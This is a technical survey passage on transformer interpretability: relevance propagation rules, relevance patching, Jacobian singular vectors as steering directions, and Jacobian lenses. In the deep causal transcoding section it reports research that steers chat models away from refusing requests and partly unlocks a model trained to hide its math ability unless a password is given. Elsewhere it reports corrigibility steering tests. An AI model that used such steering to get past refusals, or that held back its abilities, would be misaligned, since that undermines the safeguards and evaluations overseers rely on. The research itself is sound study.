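A product $y = ab$ has the derivative $b$ with respect to $a$ and $a$ with respect to $b$. Gradient times input therefore assigns $ab$ to each factor, for a total of $2ab$, twice the output. Relevance that passes through ten such products doubles each time and grows by a factor of 1,024, while relevance that travels along the residual stream doesn't grow.

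One way to restore the total is to give all the relevance to one factor, which is what happens when we freeze the other. The half rule instead gives half to each. In a program this means replacing the product with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab\big]_{\text{constant}},$$

which has the same value and half the gradient.

| Component | Total from gradient times input | Conserving rule | Same as gate freezing? |
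|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm or LayerNorm | almost zero | fixed normalization factor | yes |
| Attention | off by a covariance term | fixed attention weights | yes |
| GELU or SiLU neuron | $z\,\sigma'(z)$ instead of $\sigma(z)$ | identity rule | yes |
| Gated product | $2ab$ instead of $ab$ | half rule | no |

For a SwiGLU layer without biases, the identity rule and half rule together give the map

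$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,W_{\text{out}}\Big[\mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(Gx)\big)\,U + \mathrm{diag}\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(Gx)\odot Ux\big)\,G\Big].$$

This is the average of two exact maps, one that freezes the whole gate and one that leaves $g$ free, so it also reproduces the output exactly. For the neuron with $g = 2$ and $u = -3$, it assigns −2.642 to each branch, whereas freezing the gate assigns the full −5.285 to $u$.

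The maps differ when the input moves. The table shows the predicted change in the hidden value of that neuron.

| Move | True change | Tangent map | Gate frozen | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ rises by 0.5 | +0.881 | +0.881 | +0.881 | +0.440 |
| $g$ rises by 0.5 | −1.646 | −1.636 | 0 | −0.661 |
| Both rise by 0.5 | −0.491 | −0.755 | +0.881 | −0.220 |
| Both go to zero | +5.285 | +11.830 | +5.285 | +5.285 |

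The half rule is exact when the whole input is removed, and it accounts for changes in the gate that gate freezing misses. But when only one branch changes, it predicts half the effect or less.

### AttnLRP and the softmax

AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues proposed in 2024, also passes relevance to queries and keys. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method applies the half rule to the product of attention weights and values, so half the relevance goes to the weights. It then uses gradient times input for the softmax. With $R_{p_i}$ for the relevance of attention weight $p_i$, the score $q_i$ gets

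$$R_{q_i} = q_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i \sum_j R_{p_j}\Big).$$

Another half rule divides this between the query and the key. In the small attention example, the three methods give these results for an output of 1.731:

| Method | First token | Second token | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.072 | 1.855 | 0.197 | 2.124 |
| Fixed attention weights | 0.269 | 1.462 | 0 | 1.731 |
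| AttnLRP | 0.085 | 0.829 | 0.049 | 0.964 |

AttnLRP loses 44% of the total relevance here, all of it in the softmax. The justification for this loss is that a softmax still produces positive weights when every score is zero, so part of its output resembles a bias, which also absorbs relevance in a linear layer. However, the relevance assigned to each score is partly arbitrary, because adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevance from −0.098 and 0.197 to −0.197 and 0.295.

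Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences in which the model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. Each sentence has a distracting noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A good method should rank the subject's tokens highest. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a subject token always comes first and ½ if it always comes second.

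| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, fixed attention | AttnLRP | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not run | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | not run | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

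ALTI-Logit also holds attention weights and normalization fixed, but it counts each MLP's output as a single contribution without tracing it back through the MLP. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on Llama, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why. The best rule may therefore depend on the model family.

How well a method conserves the total doesn't seem to determine its ranking. AttnLRP conserves less than LRP with fixed attention, yet it did better on four of the six models. On BERT-base, the plain size of the gradient, which isn't designed to sum to any particular total, scored 0.718 and beat both. The test also assumes that the model relies on the grammatical subject. A model could sometimes pick the right verb form from other words, and a method that correctly identified those words would score lower.

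### Relevance patching

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use LRP coefficients to estimate activation patching. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the form of attribution patching and replaces the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \rho(a)\cdot\delta .$$

Relevance propagation needs the same number of passes as attribution patching. The experiments held the normalization factors constant and used the identity rule for activation functions and the basic rule for linear layers. Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs, also needed the half rule. The experiments used no special rule for attention, so the coefficients include the derivative of the attention pattern and the method doesn't conserve relevance through attention.

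Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts for the two-person task. The second prompt of each pair swaps the two names. They measured the Pearson correlation between estimated and true patching effects. Each cell lists the correlation for attribution patching first and for RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
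| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

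RelP does better than attribution patching for MLP outputs and the residual stream in all eight models, although the gain for Gemma's MLP outputs is small. The most striking gain is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. For attention outputs, the two methods' correlations are within 0.04 of each other in six models, and attribution patching is slightly ahead in GPT-2 small. RelP is least accurate on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where its correlation of 0.622 for MLP outputs leaves about 61% of the variance in patching effects unexplained.

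A few badly estimated activations can greatly lower a Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.006 doesn't mean that attribution patching is useless for every MLP. In GPT-2 small, RelP's clearest improvement is at the first MLP, where Nanda had found poor estimates. Kramár and colleagues predicted from their toy model that fixing the normalization factor would help with residual stream patches. These results fit that prediction but don't confirm it, because RelP also changes the treatment of activation functions, and Jafari and colleagues don't report results for each rule alone.

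A correlation also ignores scale. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. This matters for gated models because the half rule can halve the estimated effect of a change in one branch. In most of Zhang and Wang's single-head tests, GIM, which also uses the half rule, did worse than attribution patching. But GIM also changes the softmax, so its results may not apply to RelP. Zhang and Wang omitted RelP from their main comparison "due to different granularity", so we don't know how its estimates of effect size compare with those of the second-order corrections.

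### Circuits of single neurons

RelP also works for selecting the parts of a circuit. Jafari and colleagues used it to choose SAE latents for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. The resulting circuits preserved about as much of the model's performance as circuits found with integrated gradients, which needed ten integration steps. About 100 latents accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

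Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons need not be at such a disadvantage. They argue that earlier comparisons counted the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of its hidden neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries, even with integrated gradients. RelP closed most of the remaining gap to SAE latents. A circuit of about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when the activations of all other neurons were replaced with averages. RelP brought no improvement for SAE latents in the residual stream.

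Arora and colleagues then traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 of those with informative descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's neurons changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state. These interventions used the original model, so they test the selected neurons without relying on the LRP rules being right.

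### Conserved scores can still be wrong

Conservation is a weak condition, because even a method that assigned the whole score to the first token would satisfy it at the input. The basic rule also divides the output of the neuron for "Nobel" and "Peace" exactly as the tangent map does, so each word's share is twice the effect of removing that word.

For RelP, the argument from conservation is even less direct. Conservation applies to the sum of each coefficient times the current activation. RelP instead multiplies the coefficient by the difference between two activations, and those products need not add up to the same total at every layer or to the true effect of a patch. Their total is conserved if the comparison activation is zero, as in some of Arora and colleagues' experiments, and every part of the model follows a conserving rule. The good correlations are therefore an empirical finding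 that LRP theory doesn't guarantee.

The total also stays constant from one layer to the next, so the same score is counted again at every layer. If one neuron acts through a later one, both can get credit for the same effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) discusses this problem in Pythia and finds no unbiased solution. Its scoring underweights neurons that act through later MLPs, while the alternative can credit both neurons. Arora and colleagues faced a similar choice for the connections between neurons, and got better circuits by blocking the gradient through the MLPs in between so that only direct effects counted.

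RelP's agreement with other methods depends on the test. In Pythia-1B, RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much less agreement between RelP and EAP-IG in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks, which included addition, Boolean logic and science questions, covered a broader range than the two-person and verb tasks behind most other results. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.36. RelP and EAP-IG circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

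Li and Subramani also removed each circuit and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random set of components of the same size and composition. As a share of the model's original accuracy, the extra loss averaged 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits and 0.11 for RelP circuits. Part of EAP-IG's lead may come from components that every task needs, since removing another task's EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy nearly as much. That doesn't explain why removing RelP's circuits was only slightly worse than removing random components. Unlike Jafari and colleagues, Li and Subramani fixed the attention weights, so their version of RelP gives a component no credit for directing attention. Running their test with and without that rule would show whether it is responsible for RelP's weak result.

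## Singular vectors of layer-to-layer Jacobians as steering directions

Steering requires finding a vector that produces a desired kind of effect, whereas activation patching measures the effect of a displacement supplied by a second prompt. The usual steering method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), averages a layer's activations over prompts that show a behaviour, subtracts the average over prompts that show its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. The Jacobian from an early layer to a later one gives candidate vectors without examples of the behaviour.

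### The Jacobian of a stretch of layers

Let $A_l$ and $M_l$ be the Jacobians of the $l$-th attention and MLP layers, each including the normalization in front of it. With the residual path included, a small change passes through a layer as $I + A_l$ or $I + M_l$. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from layer $s$ to layer $t$ is the product

$$J_{s\to t} = (I + M_t)(I + A_t)\cdots(I + M_{s+1})(I + A_{s+1}),$$

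with the earliest layer on the right. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every path through the layers. From layer 7 to layer 32 there are 50 brackets and therefore $2^{50}$ paths, about $10^{15}$. Feature tracing follows these paths one at a time, whereas the product includes all of them.

Because of attention, the product acts on the vectors of all tokens at once. Steering usually adds the same vector at every position, so the Jacobian with respect to that vector is a $kd \times d$ matrix for a text of $k$ tokens. For a 100-token prompt in Qwen3-14B, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, this matrix has about 2.6 billion entries.

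If the layers in between contributed nothing, $J_{s\to t}$ would be the identity and every singular value would be 1. In the three-neuron example, the MLP's Jacobian has singular values of 2.82 and 0.35. Adding the residual path raises them to 3.82 and 1.35, so the ratio between them falls from about 8 to about 2.8. The singular directions stay the same here only because this Jacobian is symmetric.

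### Why the top singular vector has the largest effect

Write a small displacement of length $R$ in terms of the right singular vectors $v_i$, as $\delta = R\sum_i c_i v_i$ with $\sum_i c_i^2 = 1$. The singular vectors on the output side are perpendicular, so the predicted change in the later layer has squared length

$$|J\delta|^2 = R^2 \sum_i S_i^2\,c_i^2 .$$

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values, multiplied by $R^2$. It is largest when all the weight is on the largest singular value, which means $\delta = \pm R\,v_1$. Each later singular vector has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

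For the three-neuron MLP, $v_1$ is about $(0.86, -0.51)$. A step of 0.1 along it moves the output by 0.281, close to the predicted 0.282. A step of the same length along the other singular vector, $(0.51, 0.86)$, moves the output by only 0.036.

The calculation needs a prompt and a pair of layers, but no labelled examples or description of a behaviour. The researcher learns what a vector does afterwards by adding it and reading the model's output. Golden's steering operator, by contrast, starts from a phrase that contains the concept.

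The later point can also be the model's output. *an exploration of the j lens* uses the right singular vectors of a layer-to-output Jacobian as that layer's steering directions. Using the output favours directions in which a small step changes the predictions. It can miss a direction that strongly changes a middle layer but affects the predictions only after a larger step.

### Finding the vectors by power iteration

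Power iteration, which alternates the two Jacobian products, works for a stretch of layers as it does for a single layer. Each round multiplies the vector by $J^{\top}J$ and rescales it to length 1. The multiplication scales the component along each $v_i$ by $S_i^2$, so the component along $v_1$ grows relative to the others.

Starting from $(1, 0)$ in the example, one round gives $(0.863, -0.505)$ and a second gives $(0.858, -0.513)$, which is correct to three decimals. Each round shrinks the unwanted component relative to the wanted one by a factor of $(2.82/0.35)^2 \approx 64$, or only about 8 with the residual path included. If the two largest singular values differ by 5%, five rounds still leave 60% of the unwanted component.

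Software that only supports backpropagation can compute $Jv$ as the derivative of $(J^{\top}u)\cdot v$ with respect to $u$. This works for any $u$ because $J^{\top}u$ is linear in $u$. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) instead estimates $Jv$ in the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 from the difference between two nearby runs. It uses five rounds at the first steering step and two at each later step, where it starts from the previous direction.

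To find several singular vectors, block power iteration starts with $k$ perpendicular vectors. Each round multiplies them by $J^{\top}J$ and makes them perpendicular again, since otherwise they would all turn towards $v_1$. After the last round, the vectors span roughly the same subspace as the top $k$ right singular vectors, but each may be a mixture of those singular vectors. Diagonalizing the small $k \times k$ matrix $Q^{\top}J^{\top}JQ$, where the columns of $Q$ are the vectors from the last round, separates the mixtures into individual singular vectors.

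### MELBO and the size of the addition

A search for vectors with large downstream effects doesn't have to use a Jacobian. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, measured the effect of the full-sized vector directly. Their method, known as MELBO after the title, adds a vector $\theta$ at an early layer and maximizes the change $\Delta(\theta)$ in a later layer's activations. In its simplest form, for one prompt, the problem is

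$$\max_{|\theta| = R}\; |\Delta(\theta)|^2 .$$

When $R$ is small, $\Delta(\theta) \approx J\theta$, and the solution is $\pm R\,v_1$. The top singular vector is therefore the small-radius limit of MELBO.

At larger radii the two methods can give different directions. Suppose the response in one direction is $0.3t$ and the response in a perpendicular direction is the plateau curve from earlier, which starts with a slope of 0.066. The Jacobian ranks the first direction higher, but the second has the larger effect once $t$ exceeds about 0.26, and at $t = 1$ its effect is more than three times as large. MELBO can find the second direction if the search starts in the right place.

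The problem has many local solutions. Mack and Turner searched for them using gradient ascent from random starting points, and often required new vectors to be perpendicular to earlier ones. Most examples they tried had an intermediate "Goldilocks" radius, at which the learned vectors changed the text but left it fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually only changed the wording, so the search finds unusual directions.

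Many of the learned vectors were uninteresting. In one experiment with 32 orthogonal vectors, most only made the model rephrase its normal answer. A vector learned from a single arithmetic prompt was more useful. It made Qwen-1.8B-Base, a model without chat training, work through the problem step by step, and it raised accuracy on other problems of the same type from 11% to 63%.

### Deep causal transcoding

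Singular vectors are perpendicular, but the features a model uses may not be. Take two features with input directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are 60° apart, and suppose each changes its own perpendicular direction in the later layer with a gain of 1. Then

$$J^{\top}J = w_1w_1^{\top} + w_2w_2^{\top} .$$

The top singular vector lies halfway between $w_1$ and $w_2$ and has singular value 1.22. The second is parallel to their difference and has singular value 0.71. Moving along the first raises both features, and moving along the second raises one while lowering the other, so neither singular vector is the direction of a single feature.

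Deep causal transcoding (DCT), a successor to MELBO, tries to recover the individual features. It approximates the effect of steering across ten or more layers with a single hidden layer,

$$\Delta(R\theta) \approx \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\;\sigma(v_\ell \cdot \theta)\,u_\ell .$$

Here $\theta$ has length 1, each $v_\ell$ is a candidate steering vector, and $u_\ell$ is the change it causes in the later layer. Unlike the transcoders used for circuit tracing, DCT approximates the response to vectors that a researcher adds. Its three variants match different derivatives of that response.

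| Activation $\sigma(x)$ | What the fit uses | How it finds the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | The Jacobian | Singular value decomposition |
| $x^2$ | The second derivatives | Decomposition of the Hessian tensor |
| $e^x - 1$ | Derivatives of every order | Repeated gradient steps with very large step size |

The linear variant can recover the true features only if they are perpendicular, so it can't find more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Second derivatives can separate features that overlap moderately. In the exponential variant, fitting the hidden layer is approximately the same as maximizing the total downstream change with a penalty for similar vectors, so this variant is closely related to MELBO. It needs only gradients, and on a 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt, it learned 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one GPU.

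Most of the tests measured whether a vector changes how chat models handle requests they normally refuse. In these tests, the exponential variant generalized best to new prompts, followed by the quadratic variant and then the linear one. An approximation of the linear variant, which first projects the later layer onto 32 random directions, did better than the exact singular vectors. This is evidence that perpendicular singular vectors match the model's features poorly, although the random projection might help for some other reason.

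The exponential variant also partly unlocked a hidden ability. The test model, a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B, had been trained to solve competition problems well only when the prompt contained a password. It scored 65% with the password and 3% without. The vectors were learned from eight problems without their answers, and the best one was selected using the answers to 32 others. That vector raised the score without the password to 23% on 100 new problems.

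These methods may find useful directions because the slice is deep. Bushnaq and colleagues got weak results on language models from Jacobians between neighbouring layers. The argument for a deep slice is that later layers tend to damp arbitrary changes, so changes that survive ten layers are more likely to matter to the model's behaviour. The evidence for plateaus gives some support to the claim about damping, but directly comparing shallow and deep slices on the same behaviours would test the argument better.

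### Power Steering

Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, return to the plain Jacobian with a method they call Power Steering. It uses block power iteration to find the top singular vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 forward passes, made up of five rounds of three. This figure appears to count a batch of vectors as one pass. Some of the passes run backwards, so the method takes more compute than 15 forward passes, but still little compared with MELBO, whose search could take 100 to 1,000 gradient steps.

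They compared the method with CAA and MELBO on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's evaluations for advanced AI risks. One metric was the difference between the logits of the possible answers at the first generated token. For the other, Qwen3-14B wrote full answers, which a language model judged.

| Comparison | Logit difference | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Power Steering and CAA | Power Steering stronger | Power Steering stronger |
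| Power Steering and MELBO | nearly equal | MELBO modestly better |

Both layer-to-layer methods steered the targeted behaviour more strongly than CAA, and their vectors transferred better to the other evaluations. MELBO's advantage on written answers may come from optimizing the vector at the same size used for steering. The steering vector can also change the text over many tokens in a full answer, which a first-token metric can't measure.

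An earlier post, *Power Steering*, presents a smaller comparison on the same model. The behaviour was corrigibility, or accepting correction or shutdown by humans. Power Steering and MELBO each produced 12 vectors from a single prompt, with layer 7 as the source and layer 32 as the target. CAA used 150 prompts and one vector at layer 22. The test had 60 multiple-choice questions from each of two datasets.

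Power Steering and MELBO again changed the answers more than CAA, but large multiples of their vectors produced many unclear answers. With the CAA vector, the model still chose an answer at every strength tested. All of the methods shifted the median logit difference, but on many individual questions the difference still favored the unintended answer.

The comparison also favours the two layer-to-layer methods. From each set of 12 vectors, the experimenter chose the one that changed the evaluation's logit differences most strongly and consistently, while CAA had only one vector. The best of 12 will usually look better than a single candidate, especially if the same questions are used for selection and testing. Although the search needs no labels, the final steering vector depends on them because this selection requires labelled answers.

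The low cost makes it practical to examine every pair of layers. For Qwen3-8B and one prompt, finding 12 vectors for each pair took about half an hour on eight GPUs. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a search over all 378 pairs found a vector that made the model reason step by step about problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?". On problems like the one in the prompt, accuracy rose from about 6% to 90%. A broader test gave these results:

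| Problem type | Without steering | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same format as the prompt | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The unsteered model already multiplied correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector didn't give it the ability to do arithmetic. The vector probably helps the model handle the format with variables. The lower score on hard word problems could result from using a steering strength tuned for the other format.

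Power Steering had clear effects mainly where the model was already close to switching between two behaviours, or had an ability it wasn't using. On prompts for stories or code, the vectors mostly changed style and formatting.

### Additions beyond the linear range

Adila and colleagues recommend additions small enough for the linear approximation to hold, but in practice steering often uses much larger ones. On Qwen3-8B, setting the vector's length to 35% of the residual stream's norm gave more consistent results across layers than a fixed length. That is well above the level in Giglemiani and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small, where the slope had clearly changed by about 22%, although the models and layers differ. DCT chooses its radius $R$ by increasing it until the linear prediction for random directions is wrong by a set amount, on the assumption that meaningful computation happens where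 the response is nonlinear.

A singular vector can still be useful at that size, because steering needs a good direction but doesn't need an accurate prediction of the effect. In the three-neuron example, the tangent map predicts a change of 5.63 for a step of 2 along $v_1$ in either direction. The true change is 5.37 towards $+v_1$ and 3.89 towards $-v_1$. The direction still has a large effect, but the effect now depends on the sign. Power iteration finds a vector only up to its sign, so both signs need testing. The map of Qwen3-8B tested only one sign and may have missed useful vectors.

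*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes most of the curvature of a steering loss to the Jacobian of the later layers, and not to the behaviour that the loss measures. A simple case shows how this can happen. If the later layers were exactly linear and the loss had the Hessian $H$ with respect to their output, the curvature along a displacement $\delta$ would be

$$(J\delta)^{\top} H\,(J\delta) .$$

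The second-order term of the loss grows with the square of $|J\delta|$, so the loss tends to curve most along the directions with the largest singular values. Power iteration may therefore select directions in which a linear prediction of the loss fails at relatively small perturbations.

One remedy is to take many short steps. *FishBack* (2026) takes 30, using the matrix $J^{\top}HJ$ with $H$ set to the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to a change. The initial decomposition keeps 50 directions and takes roughly 280 partial forward passes. *FishBack* updates $H$ along the way but keeps the first $J$. Recomputing $J$ at every step took about 30 times as much compute and was less accurate, because errors in each new estimate outweighed the benefit of being up to date.

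### Large effects and meaningful ones

Steering along a direction can change a later layer a great deal without changing anything a reader would care about. In the arithmetic experiment, the top singular vector for the pair of layers didn't help, but a lower-ranked one did. On arithmetic prompts, the unsteered model's activations had only about a third as much of the top vector's direction as of a random one, but 3.7 times as much of the useful vector's. The KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions was a better filter than the singular values, but high divergence sometimes came from small changes in formatting or a single nonsensical token.

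Lower-ranked vectors are also less well defined. In the Power Steering experiments, the singular values after the first five or so were nearly equal. When singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors within the subspace they span is equally valid, so a second run could return different vectors. Useful steering vectors were among these lower-ranked vectors, and reproducing one may require saving the vector itself, since its rank doesn't identify it.

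*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* reports more than 800 orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code. If the model responded linearly and each vector caused the same change in the later layer, their sum, rescaled to the length of one vector, would have $\sqrt{800} \approx 28$ times the effect. A singular value decomposition would then return that one direction and none of the 800. The large number of vectors suggests either that they cause different changes in the later layer or that the response is strongly nonlinear.

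*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that steering almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce. The result covers random vectors and CAA-style differences of averages. It matters for inferring from steering what a prompt could make the model do, but it doesn't measure how unusual the steered activations are. There are only countably many finite prompts, so even a tiny random displacement will almost surely miss every activation they produce.

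The singular vectors also depend on the prompt, because every factor in the product does. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* finds that single-layer Jacobians have similar singular values across samples, with a few much larger than the rest, but similar singular values don't imply similar directions. In the corrigibility test, vectors computed from the summed Jacobians of 32 prompts performed about as well as those from a single prompt. The choice of target layer may matter less, since the top vectors from layer 14 to layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96 for one prompt in Qwen3-8B.

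## Averaging Jacobians over many inputs

Because the Jacobian changes from one text to the next, researchers who want a single map for many texts compute it at each of $M$ inputs and take the mean,

$$\bar J = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} J(x_m).$$

### The closest single matrix

For any matrix $A$,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|J(x_m) - A\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \|J(x_m) - \bar J\|^2 + \|\bar J - A\|^2,$$

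where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Only the last term depends on $A$, and it is zero when $A = \bar J$. The mean is therefore the closest single matrix to all the sampled Jacobians in squared error. The first term on the right is the variation of the Jacobians around their mean, which no choice of $A$ can reduce.

In a plain MLP layer, the weights are the same for every input, so averaging the Jacobian just averages each neuron's slope. A ReLU neuron that is active on half of the inputs counts at half strength on all of them. The three-neuron GELU example shows the problem. These are its Jacobians at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, followed by their mean:

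$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.169 & -1.085 \\ -1.085 & 1.002 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -0.169 & 0.085 \\ 0.085 & 0.998 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each pre-activation at the second input is the negative of its value at the first. GELU's slopes at $z$ and $-z$ add up to 1, so every neuron's average slope is exactly ½, although no neuron has that slope at either input. Raising the first entry by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.217 at one input and lowers it by 0.016 at the other, but the mean Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.1 at both.

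Averaging can cancel the slope along one path of a gated neuron. A SwiGLU neuron with $g = 2$ has a gate-path slope of −3.272 when $u = -3$ and 3.272 when $u = 3$. The mean of these slopes is zero, although changing $g$ has a large effect at both inputs.

The error of a prediction from the mean has two parts:

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \bar J\delta = \big[J(x) - \bar J\big]\delta + \text{curvature error}.$$

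Halving a small step only halves the first part of the error, as with the frozen-gate map, so the mean Jacobian can have a large relative error even for tiny steps.

### One linear map per relation

Averaging should work better when the inputs have a lot in common. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged over prompts that express the same relation, such as "Miles Davis plays the", which the model completes with "trumpet". Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token in some earlier layer, and let $o$ be the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the answer. Their map is

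$$o \approx \beta W s + b .$$

$W$ is the mean of the Jacobians $\partial o/\partial s$ over eight examples, and $b$ is the mean of the constant terms of the eight tangent maps. The factor $\beta$ would be 1 if the mean Jacobian had the right size.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an early open model, using only facts that the model got right. They scored each map by how often its top token matched the model's for new subjects. The average score was 0.43 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.59 with $\beta = 2.25$, the value they chose for this model. The constant $b$ alone scored 0.17. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the model's answer for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method they tried exceeded 6%.

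Hernandez and colleagues attribute the need for $\beta$ to layer normalization, which prevents changes in the input's scale from reaching the output. They also measured how much the output changes from one real subject to another. For four relations, the true change was on average 2.5 to 4.3 times what $W$ predicted, with considerable spread within most relations.

Activation plateaus would produce the same pattern. The plateau curve used earlier is equally flat at both ends, so averaging the two slopes still misses most of the rise between them. Sampling more subjects wouldn't correct this if every subject lies on a plateau and the jumps lie between plateaus. A single $\beta$ can correct the average size but not the differences between pairs of subjects.

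A linear regression of $o$ on $s$ would include those jumps, but with eight examples it scored lower than the mean Jacobian. Eight pairs of vectors provide little information about a matrix with thousands of columns, whereas each Jacobian contains a slope for every entry.

Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to compute how $s$ would have to change for the model to answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Such edits made the new answer the model's top prediction in 81% of cases on average. The researchers chose the layer and the rank of the inverse separately for each relation to maximize this rate. Like steering, editing depends more on a good direction than on an accurate prediction of size.

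The maps can also reveal facts that the model doesn't output. When a prompt repeated a falsehood, such as the claim that England's capital is Oslo, GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer only 2% of the time. Applying the relation's map to the subject's activation ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

### The Jacobian lens

A separate map for each relation is useful only to a researcher who already knows which relation to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average over general text instead. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, has one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

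$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The average is over source tokens $t$, target tokens $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The derivative includes changes in the attention patterns. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "final" vector is taken one layer before the last, which gave slightly cleaner results. The published pseudocode sums over $t'$ instead of averaging. If every pair of tokens counts equally and the prompts have equal length, this only rescales $J_\ell$, and the normalization in the next step removes the difference.

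To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and applies the model's own final normalization and output weights $W_U$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity gives the logit lens, an older method. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The top tokens went from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" in successive layers.

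The lens leaves out the constant term of the tangent map, so $J_\ell h_\ell$ isn't an estimate of the final vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens predicts the model's next token worse than the logit lens or the tuned lens, which uses a linear map and a constant trained to match the model's output. They consider this an advantage because the lens is meant to show intermediate steps.

The J-lens was tested for that purpose on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concept is known but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the concept changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

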